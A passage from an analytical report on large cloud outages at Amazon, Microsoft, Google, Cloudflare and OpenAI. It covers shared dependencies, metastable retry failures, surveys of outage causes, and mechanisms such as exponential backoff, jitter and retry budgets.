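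The defects do not explain why the outages grew so large and lasted so long. Microsoft's gateways redirected traffic away from dead servers, as they should. Amazon's leases expired when nobody renewed them, its health checks took failing machines out of service, and Redshift ordered replacements for machines with expired credentials. AWS reports no coding error in any of these. The server manager did accept more work than it could finish, but if that counts as a defect, so does every design that fails under a load its designers did not plan for.

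The outages also differ in how well tests of individual components could have predicted them. Microsoft might have found the lock defect with an ordinary component test, using one gateway server with as many cores as those in use and a realistic mix of traffic. Amazon's failure spread through at least four systems, from an empty address record to the withdrawal of healthy machines, and it depended on how long each system had been waiting for the one before. Testing those systems one at a time might have exposed the weakness of the server manager, but would be unlikely to have predicted the rest.

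The repairs AWS announced reflect both problems. It switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also planned to test the server manager's recovery, limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and limit incoming work according to queue length. These last three measures are meant to shorten the next outage, whatever starts it, and would not have prevented the empty DNS record. Microsoft seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage*, reports that the company is planning large changes so that it can deal with major outages within an hour.

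### What an operator's account can establish

A post-mortem is good evidence of what happened, in what order and when, which is enough to refute a general rule. The expiry of a lease in EC2 ended with a Lambda customer's program failing to run, so dividing a system into services does not always confine errors. AWS still had reason to restart its server manager after the original fault was removed, which shows that removing a fault does not always restore the system. These details are also hard to explain as public relations, since an operator gains little by falsely claiming that it had no procedure for the recovery.

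One post-mortem cannot show how often such outages happen, and a collection of published ones is a biased sample. AWS promises a public summary when an issue has broad and significant effects on customers and meets a further condition, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests or a total loss of power. A fault that stayed inside one service, or that ended when an engineer replaced a broken machine, would rarely qualify. Successful containment is therefore rarely reported publicly, and someone who read only these summaries would conclude that containment hardly ever works. Surveys that draw on companies' internal records can correct some of this bias.

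The explanations are provisional. On the day of its outage, Microsoft said only that a large number of servers were unexpectedly unavailable. In its preliminary report, it attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue on the previous day, according to Constantin. Five days later, in the final report, it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. The difference affects what to fix, because an operator can reschedule maintenance but has less control over an unexpected fault. Outsiders can use Kentik's independent measurements to check Microsoft's account of the retries and the spread of the failure, but they have only Microsoft's account of the lock.

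Claims about what would have happened otherwise are the least secure. Microsoft's statement that the three conditions would have been harmless without the defect is plausible, since they were all fairly ordinary. But the company did not repeat those conditions with the old code, and it has an interest in describing its normal margins as adequate. Both companies also left out the figures others would need to test their explanations. AWS does not give the number of servers, the time limit for a lease attempt or the queue length, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly engineers would have had to restore the DNS record for the server manager to recover on its own.

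## Post-mortems of failures through shared dependencies: OpenAI in 2024, Google and Cloudflare in 2025

The failures at Amazon and Microsoft mostly spread from a service to its callers, or from dead servers to the ones that took over their traffic. Services that never call each other can also fail together if they depend on the same thing. In the kettle shop, the accounts and stock services are separate in this way. If each is down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at once about 0.0001% of the time. If both also depend on a permission service for every request, and that service is down 0.1% of the time, they are down together just over 0.1% of the time, roughly a thousand times as often.

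### A blank field in every region

Google Cloud has a permission service of this kind, called Service Control. Customers' programs use Google's products through *APIs*, interfaces that accept requests from other programs. For each request, Service Control checks that the caller has permission and is within its *quota*, the amount of a product it may use. It looks up the rules for both in a table in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Even unrelated products, such as translation and storage, therefore depend on Service Control and its table.

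In principle, a Service Control failure should have stayed within one region, because each region runs its own copy with its own table, and Google updates the program one region at a time. On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing a new quota check region by region. The release went smoothly because no existing policy used the new code. According to Google's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy change with some blank fields entered the tables at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. Quotas apply worldwide, so the tables copy such changes to one another, and the blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a value that did not exist, had no instructions for that case, and crashed. Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

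The Service Control failure spread because every region received the same data and ran the same code. Load did not cause it, since Service Control would have crashed even with a single customer, and extra copies of it would have crashed too.

In its preliminary report, Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products and ten office products, including Gmail. Virtual machines already running continued to work. Nearly every Google API calls Service Control directly, so an error that reached only direct callers could still stop most of Google Cloud. This error spread beyond them to Google's customers, including Ventrata, which warned that some of its online orders and payments might not be going through.

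A test of Service Control alone could have found the fault, since one policy with the wrong field left blank was enough to crash it. Google says that a *feature flag*, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have caught the problem before release. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this when the regional rollout never ran the faulty code. A flag would have helped only if someone had also entered a policy that used the new check, and probably only if that policy had blank fields.

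### The rush after the repair

Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used the new check's off switch to disable it everywhere. Smaller regions began to recover first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the Spanner table they all read from. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

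The size of the region mattered because more copies starting together send more reads to the table at once. If a hypothetical large region starts 2,000 copies within one second and each reads the table once, the table receives 2,000 reads in that second. If they start at random moments over 20 seconds, it receives about 100 a second. A small region with 100 copies never exceeds that rate, even if they all start at once. Service Control had no randomised delay between attempts, so its copies stayed in step. The engineers limited how many could start at a time and sent some of the reads to other databases.

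This second failure was an overload, and the blank fields were no longer causing it. It counts against recoverability, although Google does not say whether the table would have recovered unaided. It was also much harder to find by testing than the crash, because it appears only when a whole region starts from nothing. Testing one copy of Service Control with one table would not have revealed it. Hochstein observes that a system runs differently while it is recovering, and that engineers generally find this mode very difficult to test.

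On 3 February 2026, OpenAI had an outage with the same two stages. A configuration change put an unexpected type of data into a critical part of the software, causing errors in logins and ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI (2026), most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but retries added load and slowed recovery in one region, which took two hours longer.

### A file with too many rows

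Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Every request passes through a program called the core proxy, which has separate modules for different products. The Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a request is to come from an automated program. The traits the model uses, called *features*, are listed in a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and copies to all its machines.

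On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies this file, so that users could see details of more tables. The change worked, but the query that builds the file did not specify which set of tables to read, so it began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the module had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and in the newer version of the proxy the resulting error blocked requests. Cloudflare (2025) calls the outage its worst since 2019 and says it interrupted most of the company's core traffic.

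A website depended on the proxy, the proxy on a module, the module on a file, and the file on a database's permissions. Two boundaries should have stopped the error. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the module could have rejected the file and used safe default values, and the proxy could have let traffic pass when the module failed. Testing the module with a file of 201 features would have exposed the crash, but a test of the query would have passed until the permissions changed.

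The older version of the proxy kept running but incorrectly gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers' bot-blocking rules treat low scores as a sign of automation, so they blocked many real visitors. This failure was less visible than a crash because the proxy kept handling requests and reported no error.

The failure was also hard to diagnose. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first some queries produced good files and others bad ones, and the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. Engineers became sure that the file was the trigger about two hours after the first customer errors, and most traffic was flowing again an hour later, by 14:30 UTC.

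From 14:40 to 15:30, people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's *dashboard*, the website where customers change their settings, tried again. The backlog and retries overloaded the dashboard and slowed it until engineers increased its capacity. The oversized file had caused the original outage without any extra traffic.

### Settings that spread in seconds

Google and Cloudflare both released software in stages but let data and settings spread worldwide almost at once. Cloudflare gives new software to its own employees first, then to a growing share of customers, and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. A settings change, however, reaches 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare spreads such changes quickly so that it can respond to new attacks, and Google does so to keep a customer's quota the same everywhere.

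Cloudflare's next outage came on 5 December, before it had finished changing this arrangement. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that increased how much of each request a security tool could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they turned that tool off through the global settings system. This exposed a bug that had been in the older proxy for years (Cloudflare, 2025). The code correctly skipped a disabled rule, but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

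The newer proxy, written in a different programming language, did not have this bug. Cloudflare was running two versions only because it was moving customers from one to the other, but the difference between them limited the damage. In November, the same file had caused both versions to fail, though in different ways.

A slower change can still do harm, but it gives people time to stop it. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program meant to find customers' internet addresses awaiting deletion. The program sent its request with a blank value, so the server returned every customer address block. It began deleting them one after another, and an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had disappeared from the network. Cloudflare had written the program as part of its work to prevent outages. The company's tests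 covered the steps a customer would take, but not a program making changes by itself.

Google plans to roll out policy data gradually and check it along the way. Hochstein wonders whether this could lead to a different kind of outage, caused by inconsistent data between regions. The concern is reasonable, since two regions will apply different rules to the same customer during the rollout.

Configuration changes have continued to affect several products at once. On 25 July 2026 an update incompatible with the software that received it disrupted an internal service that OpenAI uses for authentication and other functions. OpenAI (2026) reports errors in ChatGPT, its API and its coding product Codex during two periods that night. In another incident described by OpenAI, a configuration rollout made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared backend and use up the backend's capacity.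 ChatGPT logins failed, and Codex wrongly rejected requests. Better checks on the format of settings might have prevented only the first incident, because the second was an overload.

### Separate buildings, one database

Shared dependencies can also undermine precautions against equipment failure. Google's Paris region has three buildings with independent power, cooling and networks, so that the region can survive the loss of one. In April 2023 a fire led to the shutdown of one building. Spanner, Google's database, keeps several copies of its data and needs a majority of them to agree before it can proceed. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2023), the copies were not correctly distributed among the buildings, and too few remained to form a majority. The control planes of most Google Cloud services in the region relied on Spanner, so the shutdown disrupted them all. The regional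 permission service took almost two hours to recover after Spanner returned.

Each building and each copy of the database worked, so testing them individually could not have revealed the mistake, which was in where the copies were located. Someone could have found it by comparing a list of the copies with a map, or by switching off one building in a drill.

One company's service can also depend on another's. Many Cloudflare products keep settings and login data in a service called Workers KV. It runs independently in each of Cloudflare's locations, which should leave no single point of failure, but all the locations rely on one central store for data they have not cached. Part of that store was hosted by an outside cloud provider, which had an outage on 12 June 2025. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) does not name the provider, but Cloudflare's failures began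 within minutes of Google's. Just over 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and the cache answered most of the rest.

AutoRAG, one of the affected products, uses language models to search customers' documents. It relied on Workers AI to run the models, Workers AI relied on Workers KV for settings, and Workers KV relied on the outside provider. A failure at a company three steps away therefore made AutoRAG unavailable. Access, a login product, stopped all logins that depended on a person's identity. Engineers had designed it to refuse entry when it could not check the rules, since admitting everyone could be worse. Sometimes a service has to pass on a dependency's failure because it has no safe answer to give without that dependency.

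The Workers KV outage also affected Cloudflare's web delivery service in a few cities, although that service did not depend directly on Workers KV. Devices that could not register with Cloudflare's security products sent many more registration requests, which added load in those cities. An automatic system moved web traffic to nearby cities, but some traffic did not move as expected, and some visitors got slow responses or errors. A diagram of which services call which would not have shown this connection, because it came from shared machines and networks.

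Workers KV had previously stored its data with two outside providers, but keeping the copies consistent was difficult and one provider had frequent problems. Robinson and Trautmann say in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare moved to a single provider earlier in 2025. Cloudflare knew this was riskier and intended it to be temporary. When the outage came, engineers could not simply switch back, because the equipment was gone and the code no longer worked. The storage team knew about the dependency on one provider, but a team several steps away in the chain of dependencies could easily have designed its product without considering it.

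### Twenty minutes of cached addresses

OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of *clusters*, groups of machines managed by Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines. Each cluster has a control plane and a *data plane*, which does the work for users, such as running language models. OpenAI had designed the data plane to run without the control plane, but programs in the data plane looked up one another's addresses through DNS, which relied on the control plane to keep those addresses current. ChatGPT, the API and the video product Sora all had this dependency.

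On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring service to make its systems more reliable. The service ran on every machine and sent requests to the control plane. A larger cluster sent more requests, and each request took more work to answer, so a cluster with 100 times as many machines could create 10,000 times the load. OpenAI had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and found nothing wrong. It had also checked how much memory and processor time the service would use in every cluster, but not how much load it would place on the control plane.

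In the largest clusters, the control plane became overloaded. Users noticed nothing at first because each machine had cached the addresses it needed, but those addresses expired over about 20 minutes, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024).

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The rollout to all clusters begins |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Users first notice minor effects, and engineers identify the cause |
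| 3:20 p.m. | The rollout finishes |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on users reaches its peak |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

The rollout was almost finished when the first alert fired, and the outage peaked 20 minutes after the rollout ended, which fits the lifetime of the cached addresses. The cache protected users from brief interruptions, but here it also hid the damage from anyone watching the products for errors. When the addresses expired, machines had to look them up again, which put more load on the DNS servers and the control plane.

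A test of the monitoring service alone would probably not have revealed this. Engineers could have measured the service's load on the control plane at two cluster sizes and worked out how quickly the load grew. But to see ChatGPT fail, they would have needed to test on a large cluster until the cached addresses expired.

Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, says that the hosting company Render had experienced something similar, and that a few lines of configuration could have made OpenAI's outage much less severe. A post on ahmet.im argues that the monitoring service was only the trigger and that the real cause was DNS's dependence on the control plane. Removing that dependence would have protected users from other control-plane failures too, but the control plane would still have been overloaded.

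This outage was not clearly a metastable failure, because the monitoring service was still running and causing the load. Clusters began to recover as soon as engineers removed it. Some continued to have problems because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time, much as Service Control's copies later did at Google. For most of the outage, though, engineers struggled to remove the monitoring service itself.

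### Losing the tools for repair

OpenAI's engineers knew the cause 80 minutes before the first cluster recovered, but to remove the monitoring service they had to send a command to the control plane, which was too busy to accept it. They simultaneously made clusters smaller, blocked network access to the control plane's management interface, and gave the control plane more servers. Together these measures freed enough capacity for the command to get through. A Kubernetes feature that can put administrators' requests ahead of those from ordinary programs might have helped, according to ahmet.im. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI was using it.

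At Google, the off switch still worked, but the outage also took down the status page, so Google could not post its first notice until about an hour in. Some customers lost their monitoring too because it ran on Google Cloud. They had no warning and could not tell how badly the outage was affecting their own products.

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products. In both of its late-2025 outages, those protections kept some engineers from the tools they needed. The customer dashboard's login page also relied on a Cloudflare product to check whether visitors were human. When that product went down in November, customers who were not already logged in could not change settings that might have helped them. In June, the emergency control for disconnecting Cloudflare's WARP app had also failed, because it depended on Workers KV.

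Such dependencies are easy to miss because an emergency tool can work for years while the system it is meant to repair is healthy, so a useful test has to disable the rest of the system first. At Cloudflare, only a handful of people used to have emergency access, and it covered few of the tools they would have needed. The company has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill with them in April 2026.

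## What surveys of many outages show

Several research groups have collected public outage reports and sorted them by cause, which gives some idea of how common cascading and metastable failures are. The main count of metastable failures is from 2022, and newer surveys cover outages in general.

### Twenty-one failures in 600 reports

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public post-mortems from cloud providers' incident pages, engineers' own collections and weekly digests of outages. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that amplified the problem and outlasted the trigger, and repairs typical of metastable failures, such as heavy load shedding. They found 21 metastable failures, with four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft Azure and the other nine at organisations including IBM, Spotify and Facebook. The Twitter incident, which they knew from internal data, brought the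 total to 22 failures at 11 organisations.

Twenty-one in 600 is 3.5%. Among 15 major Amazon outages over a decade, Huang and colleagues counted at least four metastable failures, or 27%. Two things could explain the higher share. Amazon publishes summaries only of its worst outages, and a failure that does not end by itself is more likely to become one of them. The summaries are also long, which gives readers a better chance of spotting a feedback loop. The Amazon figure is also very uncertain. Even if the 15 outages were a random sample, four out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 11% to 52%.

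The 3.5% may be too low even for public reports, because many of them give too little detail to classify the failure. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) found that about 46% of a year's reports from Azure and Google gave no cause. If the same were true of the 600, the 21 failures would make up about 6.5% of the reports that gave a cause. The figure could also be too high, since Huang and colleagues marked several of the 21 as merely plausible. It also depends on the definition of metastable, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues include self-sustaining oscillation, which a search for lasting overload could miss.

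Huang and colleagues also recorded what the 21 failures had in common.

| Feature | Share of the 21 failures |
|---|---|
| Retries helped sustain the failure | Over 50% |
| Operators shed load directly | Over 55% |
| An engineer's error was a trigger | About 45% |
| A load spike was a trigger | About 35% |
| The failure had more than one trigger | About 45% |

These shares are approximate. The survey lists a load spike in at least ten of the 21 incidents, which is closer to half. The figure for load shedding partly reflects the method, because load shedding was one of the signs the researchers searched for. Retries may also be over-represented, since they are easier to recognise in a report than a loop such as the one at Twitter, which the company's engineers repeatedly misread.

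"Engineer's error" covers faulty settings, faulty new code and old bugs that nobody had noticed. In one Azure incident, engineers rushed out inefficient code on the Friday before a holiday weekend. Traffic was low, so nothing went wrong until people returned to work and the normal load overwhelmed the system.

The list gives durations for 18 of the failures, which lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, with a median of about five and a half hours.

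### Repairs that increased the danger

Some operators responded to one metastable failure in a way that made another more likely. In June 2014, part of Amazon's SimpleDB database lost power. Its storage servers had to keep contacting a locking service to remain part of the system, and when that service became overloaded, they retried several times and then withdrew. Amazon's engineers concluded that the servers should keep retrying instead of withdrawing so soon. More retries might have helped during a brief fault, but they could make an overload worse. The next year, storage servers in another Amazon database, DynamoDB, kept retrying requests for information about which servers belonged to the system, and a metastable failure followed.

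Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to understand the load spikes and retries in their first incident. In the second incident, this logging made every retry use more resources, which slowed the system and caused more retries.

Drexler expects developers to learn from early, small failures. These engineers studied their failures with full access to their systems, and still chose changes that could strengthen the feedback loop. Outsiders who classify failures from a few paragraphs of public text are likely to make mistakes too.

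### How often load is among the causes

An older survey, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016), covers more outages. It found 597 unplanned outages in news reports about 32 popular internet services from 2009 to 2015, but the reports gave no cause for 355 of them. The table shows the most common causes of the other 242. An outage with several causes appears in several rows.

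| Cause | Outages | Share of outages with a known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 22% |
| Network failure | 52 | 21% |
| Software bug | 51 | 21% |
| Wrong configuration | 34 | 14% |
| Excess load | 31 | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 12% |
| Power failure | 21 | 9% |

(Gunawi and colleagues give lower percentages because they divide by the total number of causes instead of the number of outages.)

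The survey traces excess load to users, upgrades, wrong settings and flawed recovery, and calls the last of these a "recovery storm". In one case, a load-balancing system switched on its protection against attacks and sent some visitors to a test to check that they were human. The visitors' programs responded with more retries, which made the overload worse. This case closely resembles a metastable failure, though the survey appeared five years before Bronson's group introduced that term. The survey does not count recovery storms separately.

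Talluri and colleagues provide more recent data, although their breakdown by cause covers only 2020. Configuration errors were the most common cause, followed by overload and network problems. Configuration errors were especially dominant in outages that affected several regions, which fits the later failures at Google and Cloudflare. Overload and failing machines were also leading causes of outages that affected one service in one region.

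*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) applies a similar sorting to systems that run large language models. It divides 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the *inference engine*, the program that runs the model.

None of these three surveys can provide a rate for metastable failures, because their categories record what went wrong but not whether the failure continued after that problem was gone. For example, IBM's three-day failure began with a software bug and continued because of retries, but a survey by cause could list it simply as a bug.

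### Failures between correct systems

An outage can also come from a mismatch between two systems that each follow their own specification. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, call this a *cross-system interaction failure*. At Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that a user-identification service was using no resources. The quota system treated this zero as the service's expected load and reduced its allowance, causing an outage that affected Gmail and YouTube.

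They examined 55 public reports, made up of 20 recent ones from Google Cloud, 20 from Azure and all 15 of Amazon's summaries. Eleven of the outages (20%) fitted the definition. These lasted from ten minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also affected other services. The median for the metastable failures was about three times as long, though Huang's group may have found long failures easier to recognise.

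Tang and colleagues exclude cases in which a service simply goes down and its caller fails to handle the outage, so the share of outages that crossed a boundary between systems was probably above 20%. This 20% should not be added to the 27% for metastable failures at Amazon, because both surveys used Amazon's summaries and may have counted some of the same outages.

Public reports rarely explained the disagreements in detail, so Tang and colleagues also studied bug reports from seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They took a random sample of 360 serious, resolved bug reports that mentioned at least two of the systems, and found 120 interaction failures. In one, the data-processing program Spark required file sizes to be zero or more, but the storage system HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1.

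Another failure involved Flink, which processes data, and YARN, which allocates machines. Flink allowed YARN half a second to respond to requests for computing capacity. When YARN took longer, Flink repeated every outstanding request and added new ones. The total passed 4,000 and overloaded YARN.

The researchers selected reports that named more than one system, so the 120 failures do not give a rate for bugs in general. They do show that a defined interface can still be interpreted in two ways. This counts against testing components one at a time, but less clearly against predictability as defined earlier, because that definition also allows tests of interfaces. Nearly three quarters of the 120 failures appeared as crashes, so running the two systems together could have exposed many of them. Tang and colleagues built a tool to do this for Spark and the database Hive, and it found 15 new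 discrepancies. Such tests seem to be rare. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check how parts work together, included another system that Spark depends on.

### Retry code that tests do not reach

Retries sustained at least half of the metastable failures in Huang's survey. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) studied 70 retry bugs in eight popular open-source Java applications. In ten, the program did not wait between attempts. Another 13 involved the limit on attempts, which was usually missing or ineffective. These 23 bugs are the most likely to contribute to a retry storm. In 16 others, the program did not retry an error it could have recovered from, so reducing retries everywhere would make some programs less reliable.

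One bug made the database HBase retry a failed step without pause. The step was part of reassigning data, and it failed because information about a server had not yet been updated. The retries held up other tasks. A restart ends such a failure only if it clears whatever sustains it, and restarting HBase did not, because HBase saved unfinished tasks and resumed them. Developers had to release new code that waited longer after each attempt.

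Almost 10% of the applications' unit tests, which check small pieces of code, ran code that could retry. These tests hardly ever caused a retry, because temporary errors are very rare during testing. At most 0.5% of the tests deliberately introduced such errors, and most of those checked little more than whether the program noticed the error. Stoica and colleagues found more than 100 new bugs by adding artificial errors to existing tests and searching the code with a language model and other tools. This suggests that better component tests could remove many faults in retry code, though nobody knows how many of the bugs would have caused an outage.

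Talluri and colleagues show why an average failure rate is a poor guide to how well retries work. They simulated a chain of five services with up to three retries at each step. In one run, every request had a 1% chance of failing. In the other, failures followed the pattern of user complaints about Instagram, which came in bursts. About 100 times as many requests failed permanently in the second run.

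If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failure, all four attempts in a row will fail for one in 100 million requests. If a service instead works perfectly 98% of the time and fails half of all attempts during the other 2%, the average failure rate is still 1%, but all four attempts in a row will fail for about one in 800 requests.

### The largest outages of 2026

Recent cloud outages have had varied causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a list in the trade magazine CRN, begins with Microsoft's November failure. At least four of the other nine outages began with something other than overload. Drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. A cooling failure disrupted an Amazon data centre in the eastern United States, and a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres in October.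 Cloudflare's clean-up program removed customers' network routes in February. At most six of the ten can therefore have begun as overloads. At least one, Microsoft's, was a cascade.

An outage that starts with equipment can also involve faulty software. Google also blamed a wrongly configured controller in the power system for the London outage, which disrupted services for about six hours. A survey could reasonably record it under power, configuration or both.

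Ten outages that a magazine considers important are not a representative sample. Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, ranked an earlier list by the number of users affected, the duration and the companies' influence on businesses that resell technology. That list includes a power failure in the US Virgin Islands and government internet shutdowns in Iran, from which we can learn little about how cloud services fail.

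Even the role of cyberattacks depends on whose outages one counts. Millward cites a report by the software company Splunk that attributes about 30% of downtime events at large companies to cybersecurity problems. Haranas writes that the year's major cloud incidents came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. Both can be right, because Splunk's figures cover companies' own systems as well as the cloud services they rent.

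### Why there is no containment rate

All these surveys draw on failures that somebody considered worth reporting. Suppose that two companies each publish a post-mortem for every fault that spreads beyond the service where it began and that service's direct callers. In one year, the first company has 1,000 faults and contains 99% of them, while the second has 50 and contains 80%. Each company publishes ten post-mortems, so their public records look the same.

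Metastable failures can go unreported too. The one at Twitter never came close to a public outage. The time of day can also keep users from noticing a failure. When GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, failed in July 2020, its engineers began investigating at 4:06 a.m. UTC. Users reported nothing at first, because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Talluri and colleagues point out that such a delay can let an operator finish the repair before anyone notices.

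The reports that do appear vary in quality. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine cloud systems as sources of incident reports. They rejected three because most of those systems' reports had too little detail about causes or repairs. They also rejected Amazon, whose reports were thorough, because there were only 17. Many reports from the other five contained little more than a notice that the problem was over. A single fault can also produce a separate report for each service it affects, so counting reports without removing duplicates gives too much weight to faults that spread.

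Classification adds more uncertainty. Tran and colleagues had two people independently mark the summary, cause and repair in each report, then measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores were about 0.9 for reports from Google and Azure but only about 0.63 for those from GitHub and the software company Atlassian. This task only required finding statements already in the text. Deciding whether a failure would have continued without its trigger takes more interpretation, so agreement about metastability could well be lower.

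None of these surveys has enough data to calculate a containment rate. That would require an operator's complete record of faults, including those no customer noticed, and how far each one spread. Internal records that cover only serious incidents would have the same gap as public ones.

Outage reports from Amazon, Google and Microsoft give some indirect evidence that many infrastructure failures stop before they reach the services that depend on them, though the reports cannot show what share do. In these reports, Talluri and colleagues found that computing, networking and management services failed most often, while data-analysis and AI services failed least. Data-analysis services need computers and networks, so if every failure in computing and networking reached them, they should fail at least as often as the services they depend on. Talluri and colleagues think that user-facing services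 probably fail less often because they are built to tolerate faults. But operators may also leave some affected services out of their reports, and a fault in one part of a computing service may never affect the machines that a particular data-analysis service uses.

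## Measures that confine failures, and their record in operation

Public outage reports leave out the faults that a retry or a spare machine absorbed before users noticed, but engineers at cloud companies see those faults too. Isaacs and colleagues, "speaking as employees at a hyperscaler" (a company that runs very large clouds), write that timeouts, retries, load shedding and similar mechanisms prevent or mitigate "the vast majority of failures in the public cloud". They give no figures, and four of the six work at AWS, which has an interest in the claim. But their paper is about the failures that get past these mechanisms, and a lower estimate would have made its subject seem more urgent.

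The claim is also believable because engineers understand how the mechanisms work. Each one interrupts a particular feedback loop or blocks a particular path by which failures spread, and engineers can often calculate the benefit with simple arithmetic.

### Waiting before a retry

*Exponential backoff* doubles the wait after each failed attempt, and *jitter* makes the wait partly random, so that callers who failed together do not all return together. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents the software kits that customers' programs use to call Amazon's cloud, gives the formula

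*wait* = *r* × *b* × 2ⁿ,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, *b* is a base delay, and *n* is the number of retries already made. The product *b* × 2ⁿ stops growing at 20 seconds. The base delay is 50 milliseconds for faults that usually pass quickly, and one second if the service has refused a request because it is getting too many. Without jitter, clients that fail together keep retrying together, as the restarting copies of Google's permission service did in 2025.

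When the game Pokémon GO launched in 2016, retries from players' phones synchronized and hit the servers in spikes. Niantic, the developer, later added backoff and jitter, which curbed the spikes, according to Google's account of the launch, reprinted by High Scalability.

Backoff delays load but does not necessarily reduce it. Suppose 1,000 new customers a second arrive at a failing website, and each tries three times. Without backoff, the site gets about 3,000 attempts a second. If each customer waits a minute before each retry, the site gets 1,000 a second during the first minute, 2,000 during the second, and 3,000 from then on. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, explains that new customers keep arriving at the same rate because they do not know others have backed off. The delay helps if the overload ends within a minute or two. If it lasts longer, the customers waiting to retry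 form a hidden queue that can slow recovery.

Backoff works much better with a fixed group of callers that each finish one request before starting the next. If 100 such programs each take 0.1 seconds per request, they send 1,000 requests a second. If each waits another 0.9 seconds after a failure, they send only 100. In Brooker's simulations of a long overload, backoff had almost no effect on traffic from a very large number of independent clients, but was effective with a limited number that worked one request at a time. A single program can behave like an unlimited number of clients if it starts a separate task for every request.

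Backoff also works in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' small model, where new requests alone stay within the server's capacity, so the server only needs time to catch up.

### A budget for retries

A *retry budget* limits retries as a share of a client's traffic. *Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's handbook, describes two limits used together. Each request gets at most three attempts, and each client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the first limit alone, load can almost triple when a data centre is refusing most requests. Adding the second limit keeps load to about 1.1 times normal.

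Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 requests a second. If they all fail and callers retry each one three times, it receives 4,000. A 10% retry budget limits retries to a tenth of normal requests, so the service receives at most 1,100. By the safe-load formula, a service that can complete 1,000 requests a second is then safe up to 909 instead of 250, provided that nothing else reduces its capacity. The service that collapsed after twenty seconds of interference was running at 700, so it would have been well inside the safe range with a budget.

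A retry budget helps more in a chain of services. If five layers each add 10% in retries, the load on the database at the bottom rises by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, whereas three attempts at each layer could multiply it by 243. The budget has almost no downside in ordinary conditions, because if 1% of requests fail, the client can retry them all.

Google also allows only the layer directly above an overloaded service to retry. If its retries fail, that layer returns either a simpler answer or an error that signals the layers above it not to retry. Each request carries a count of earlier attempts. When a server receives many second and third attempts, neighbouring servers are probably overloaded too, so it signals callers not to try them.

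Most budgets use a *token bucket*, a counter that retries draw down and successes refill. In AWS's updated kits, the bucket starts with 500 tokens. A retry after a passing fault takes 14 tokens, which the client gets back if that retry succeeds, and a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds one. In a total outage, a client can therefore make 35 retries before it has to stop retrying, while its first attempts continue as normal. AWS says the bucket starts to drain when about 22% of requests fail. That figure fits faults that affect each attempt independently. If the same requests fail all three attempts, the two retries for each request take 28 tokens, and the bucket drains once more than about one request in 29 fails.

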